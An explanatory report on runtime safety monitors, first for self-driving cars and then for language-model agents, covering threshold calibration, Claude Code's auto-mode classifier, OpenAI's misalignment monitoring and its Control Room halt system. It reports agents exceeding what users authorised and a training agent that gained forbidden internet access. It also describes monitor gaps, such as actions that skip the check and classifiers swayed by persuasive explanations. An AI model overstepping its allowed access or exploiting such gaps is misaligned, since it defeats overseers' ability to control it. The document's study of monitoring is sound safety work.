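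These numbers will not carry over to real cars. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can happen. Their method also prevented the monitor from causing crashes, which its false alarms could do on real roads. In the two settings with extra vehicles, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.4% of time steps in the first version to 0.8% in the fifth. At ten steps a second, the higher rate is nearly 300 false alarms an hour.

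The result limits one of the main attractions of monitors, that engineers need not repeat their safety proof after every update to the primary controller. They can still avoid repeating it if the proof covers every action the controller could take, as it does for a monitor that blocks any action leading out of the safe set. But after an update they must remeasure a miss rate, and recalibrate a threshold if its statistical guarantee comes from data recorded with the old controller. An engineer who combined the fifth version's crash rate with the coverage measured on the second would have underestimated crashes by 39%, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change, which takes much more work than testing them separately.

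### Which perception errors cause collisions

Designers who want to weight errors by their consequences need to know which ones lead to crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) added errors to the information that a simulated car received about its surroundings. The car had to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other cars, which had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. Of 18,356 runs, 8,695 had no added errors, and about 1% of those ended in a collision.

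| Added error | Odds of a collision, relative to no added error |
| --- | --- |
| A real car goes undetected | 5.2 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 |
| Cars appear in the wrong direction | 2.5 |
| A nonexistent car appears | 2.2 |
| Information arrives late | 1.8 |
| Cars appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 (could be chance) |

Missed cars were the most dangerous, but imaginary ones also more than doubled the odds of a collision.

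Errors of the same size had widely different effects. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotating them 25 degrees to the left had no clear effect, probably because all the traffic came from the left. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line raised the odds of a collision sixfold, but doing the same with the third car lowered them.

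A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. At 54 km/h, a car travels 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds, about the average closest distance between cars in the undisturbed runs. In 0.29 seconds, it travels only half that distance.

Nascimento and colleagues also varied how often the errors occurred. Error probabilities of 1% and 5% had no clear effect, 10% more than doubled the odds of a collision, and 50% raised them more than eightfold. In half of the conditions, the software randomly added or omitted the error at each step, about 70 times a second. In the other half, the error was either present or absent for the whole run. On average, both methods corrupt the same share of the information, but the step-by-step errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and the whole-run errors by 3.9.

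The danger of missed detections can depend on how many occur in a row. In a scenario from Salvi and colleagues, a car's software stops tracking a stopped car after missing it in nine consecutive images, and five more misses, 14 in all, lead to a crash. Scattered misses do no harm in this scenario.

A noise requirement that gives only a standard deviation or an average miss rate therefore leaves out most of what determines the danger. A better requirement would specify which objects the system must track, how long it may lose them, which directions of position error are dangerous, and how old the information may be. For this junction, the requirement might be that the system never loses the nearest approaching car for more than 0.3 seconds. Designers would have to set the limits for each driving task, because the experiment covered only one junction and a simple controller that looked for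 gaps in traffic.

Designers also have to decide which causes of error the monitor must handle. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) list sensor faults, unfamiliar weather and light, types of object the network never learned, familiar objects that look unusual, and deliberate attacks. They warn against equating unfamiliarity with danger, because a network can be right about a strange image and wrong about an ordinary one. Adding random noise to test images covers only a small part of this list.

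### What engineers lack when they write requirements

Malleswaran and Dinakaran (2022), in *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, interviewed ten specialists, mostly from the car industry, and checked their findings in a workshop. The specialists lacked metrics for judging a monitor and a clear description of the conditions the system was meant to work in. They also found it hard to identify conditions that software could check while the car was driving. The monitor had to be fast and use little computing power, often without access to the inside of the network. The specialists struggled with the trade-off between safety and reliability, and did not agree on what "runtime" meant. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but most of these problems would hinder a derivation like Pai's.

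Ferreira and colleagues explain why it is hard to find conditions that a monitor can check. A laser scanner's distance reading is enough to stop a factory robot in time, but a car can't stop for everything its laser detects, and the raw pixels from its camera don't directly show whether a collision is near. The monitor therefore has to check the network that interprets the pixels. Ferreira and colleagues recommend using hazard analysis to find the situations in which a network's error would be dangerous, such as particular speeds and distances, and building monitors for those situations. They say researchers had not yet tried this for monitors of learned perception.

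Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) say that engineers mostly decide what to monitor by judgement. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* offers a more systematic method, which starts from the safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. For each claim in that argument, engineers ask what could prove it wrong once the system is in service. They then specify what to monitor, how to judge it, and what result should trigger a response.

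One claim in the example is that a self-driving car's object detector meets its safety requirement. Too many missed detections across the fleet in a set period would count against the claim, and so would a software update, because the earlier test results might no longer apply. A team following this method would have reason to remeasure a monitor's coverage whenever the primary controller changed. Counting missed detections in service is harder, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian usually keeps no record that anyone was there.

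## Monitors of language models

The developer of a language model, unlike a carmaker, can store everything the system did in a run and look for missed detections afterwards. This makes a monitor's error rates easier to measure, although someone still has to decide which stored runs were unsafe.

The language model is the primary controller. It may be answering a question or working as an agent, carrying out a task by running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. The monitor is separate software, often another language model, that scores the output or actions as they appear. When the score crosses a threshold, the backup action is to refuse the latest command or stop the run.

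### Many steps, one false alarm

A monitor that scores every step of a run can raise a false alarm at any step. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% over a run of 500 steps, the designer would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 per step. Errors within a run are rarely independent, though. If the task concerns computer security, every step may look suspicious for the same reason, so the false alarms cluster in a few runs. The designer usually doesn't know how strong this effect is.

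*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* avoids the problem because its two error rates apply to whole runs. A step may be a token (a word or part of one), a step of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. A verifier, which is usually a separate model, gives each step t a score sₜ, and lower scores mean more danger. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step that scores below a threshold λ. The two risks are then:

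- false-alarm risk = P(at least one sₜ < λ, given that the run is safe);
- missed-detection risk = P(every sₜ ≥ λ, given that the run is unsafe).

A run sets off an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ, so the designer can reduce each run to that score and ignore how errors at different steps are related.

### Setting the threshold from recorded runs

Suppose a developer has recorded 999 safe runs and wants false alarms on no more than 1% of new ones. The developer sorts the runs' minimum scores and sets the threshold λ at the tenth-lowest, which leaves nine of the recorded runs below it.

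This works because adding the minimum score of one new safe run brings the list to 1,000 scores, and if the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank. It falls below λ only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the verifier.

In general, if a threshold would flag k of n recorded safe runs, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

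(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this conformal risk control. With fewer than 99 safe runs, even a threshold that flags none of them cannot guarantee 1%.

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For any one set of 999 runs, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and it will exceed 1% nearly half the time. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also tests a stricter version that keeps the true rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, an exact calculation allows the threshold to flag only four of the 999 runs instead of nine, and this lower threshold misses more unsafe runs.

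### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not limit misses. A verifier that gave random scores would still meet the 1% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only about 1% of unsafe runs of similar length. The same method can limit misses instead if the developer has recorded enough unsafe runs, at least 99 for a limit of 1%. The developer then has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results. The researchers knew of no earlier language-model monitor with a guarantee on misses.

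The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all kinds of tasks. Suppose nine runs in ten are routine programming, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the rest are security work, with a rate of 9.1%. The overall rate is 1%, but the security engineers get a false alarm in about one run in 11. Calibrating separately for each kind of task would fix this, but it would require collecting enough safe runs for each.

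The guarantee also no longer holds if the agent's behaviour changes, and longer tasks alone can be enough. If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate on runs of 100 steps and the agent starts to take 1,000, the rate per run rises to 9.6%, assuming each 100-step stretch is independent. An update to the model can also change the miss rate, as happened with the simulated cars whose monitor caught a smaller share of crashes after more training.

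Wrong labels can also cause missed detections. If ten of the 999 runs labeled safe were really unsafe and had the lowest scores, they would use up the entire allowance for false alarms. The threshold would then sit below the score of every run that was actually safe, and new unsafe runs would be more likely to pass.

### Maths problems and harmful conversations

The researchers compared the single threshold with two versions of a monitor called e-valuator. As the run proceeds, e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, the chance of it reaching 100 in a successful run would be at most 1%, however long the run. But e-valuator has to learn the ratio from recorded runs, so the guarantee can fail. The second version sets its threshold from another batch of successful runs.

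In the first experiment, two models attempted maths problems, and a run counted as "unsafe" if its answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both versions of the single threshold kept false alarms within their limits, but the first version of e-valuator exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions.

The single threshold raised its correct alarms about halfway through a solution on average, much earlier than e-valuator. The comparison is slightly biased against e-valuator because each monitor's average covers only the failures it caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower.

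The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of statistical method. With a verifier trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning, the monitors caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions when set to allow false alarms on about 30% of correct ones. With Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation to measure, they caught about half. Even with the better verifier, few people would keep using a maths assistant that interrupted three in ten correct solutions.

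In an experiment on FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, a verifier trained on similar data helped the monitors catch nearly every harmful response. In a second experiment, on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, the monitors relied on Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and caught fewer than 80%.

### A deployed monitor of coding agents

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor that many programmers use in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve so many. In auto mode, a classifier instead decides whether each command can run.

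The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same information with step-by-step reasoning and can reverse the decision.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
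| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only reduce false alarms and add misses, because both stages must agree before the monitor blocks an action. On the real actions, it overturned 95% of the first stage's false alarms and about 11% of its correct detections. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would be worthwhile as long as a miss was less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

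A false-alarm rate of 8.5% would have interrupted users often, which is a reason to accept that ratio even though it may look too low for a monitor meant to stop an agent from deleting a production database. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 17, so the agent would often come close to the limit or pass it. The full system would block about one. Users who couldn't tolerate the interruptions could return to a mode with no checks, much as an F-16 pilot could switch off ground collision avoidance.

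Anthropic also limited the disruption from each false alarm. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so the false alarm adds one retry. If every block ended the session instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would end 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions, assuming independent errors.

The choice of what information to give the classifier also trades missed detections against false alarms. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad command. A version that received only the commands missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

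The 17% miss rate comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, and dangerous actions that nobody noticed might be harder for the classifier to detect too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic recommends auto mode as a replacement for running without checks, and advises against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

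### How the miss rate depends on the test

Later tests gave very different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

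besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much less favourable outside test. It used 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of code and restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
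| Clearly dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's authority | 52 | 17% |
| Actions in the outside test | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the kind of danger probably explains more of the spread in results. Recognising a plainly destructive command is easier than judging whether "clean up the old branches" covers branches on a shared server. False alarms were also far more common in the outside test, at 19.8%. A language model did the initial labelling in that test, with some human checking, so part of the gap may be due to disagreement about what the user had authorised.

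The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses in that test were actions that never reached the classifier. Claude Code lets some actions through without a check, including edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them later. Skipping the check keeps the agent fast, but it can make the miss rate of the whole system much higher than the classifier's.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the monitor is useful.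 But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce the same figure if each session contained 26 harmless actions.

### Before, during or after the action

Claude Code's monitor checks actions before they happen, so a dangerous action gets through only if the monitor misclassifies it or never receives it. Each check delays the action, so it makes sense to reserve such checks for actions that are hard to undo.

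Checking actions one at a time can also miss a danger that builds up over many steps. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argues that when a model works alone for hours or days, checks on individual actions no longer reveal what the model is working toward overall. A monitor that reviews the whole run can find this kind of danger, but only after the model has taken some of the steps.

A monitor that scores text as the model writes it lets through whatever comes before the alarm. In the maths experiment, that was about half the solution. The developer could hold the text back until the monitor had scored it, but the user would have to wait.

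Some monitors run alongside the agent without delaying its actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build agents on its models, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. For some types of request, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation automatically. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

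According to IT Brief UK, an early version of OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests. Human reviewers can handle that rate, which is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, but it doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current traffic among the company's checks on a later version. Audits can find missed problems because they don't depend on an alert.

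OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes that later design. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the job. The F-16's monitor follows the opposite rule and takes no action in uncertain cases. The difference is reasonable because pausing a training job loses time and money, while an unneeded pull-up can endanger a pilot.

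### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to stop the job. OpenAI repeated the figure in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitor halts a job by sending its identification number to the central system. When the job next requests output from the model, the servers check whether it still has permission and reject the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If the central system fails, the servers reject every request it covers, which causes many false alarms at once but no missed halts.

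The 35 seconds are only the last part of the latency, which also includes the time to detect the problem and decide what to do. Suppose an agent takes one action every five seconds.

| Delay | Actions completed in that time |
| --- | --- |
| 35 seconds, the longest halt time | 7 |
| 30 minutes, the target for an alert | 360 |
| 1 hour, for the alert and the staff's review | 720 |
| 2.5 hours | 1,800 |

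The last row describes a real incident. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet, which it was not supposed to have. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. The final halt took 35 seconds, so making it instant would have barely reduced the total delay.

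OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if the monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. This removes the wait for a human decision, but a false detection will also stop the job before anyone can correct it. Training is supposed to run without internet access, so safe jobs should rarely trigger the rule. Automatic halts would be harder to justify for behaviour that is only sometimes dangerous, such as deleting files, because a person may need time to find out what the agent was supposed to do.
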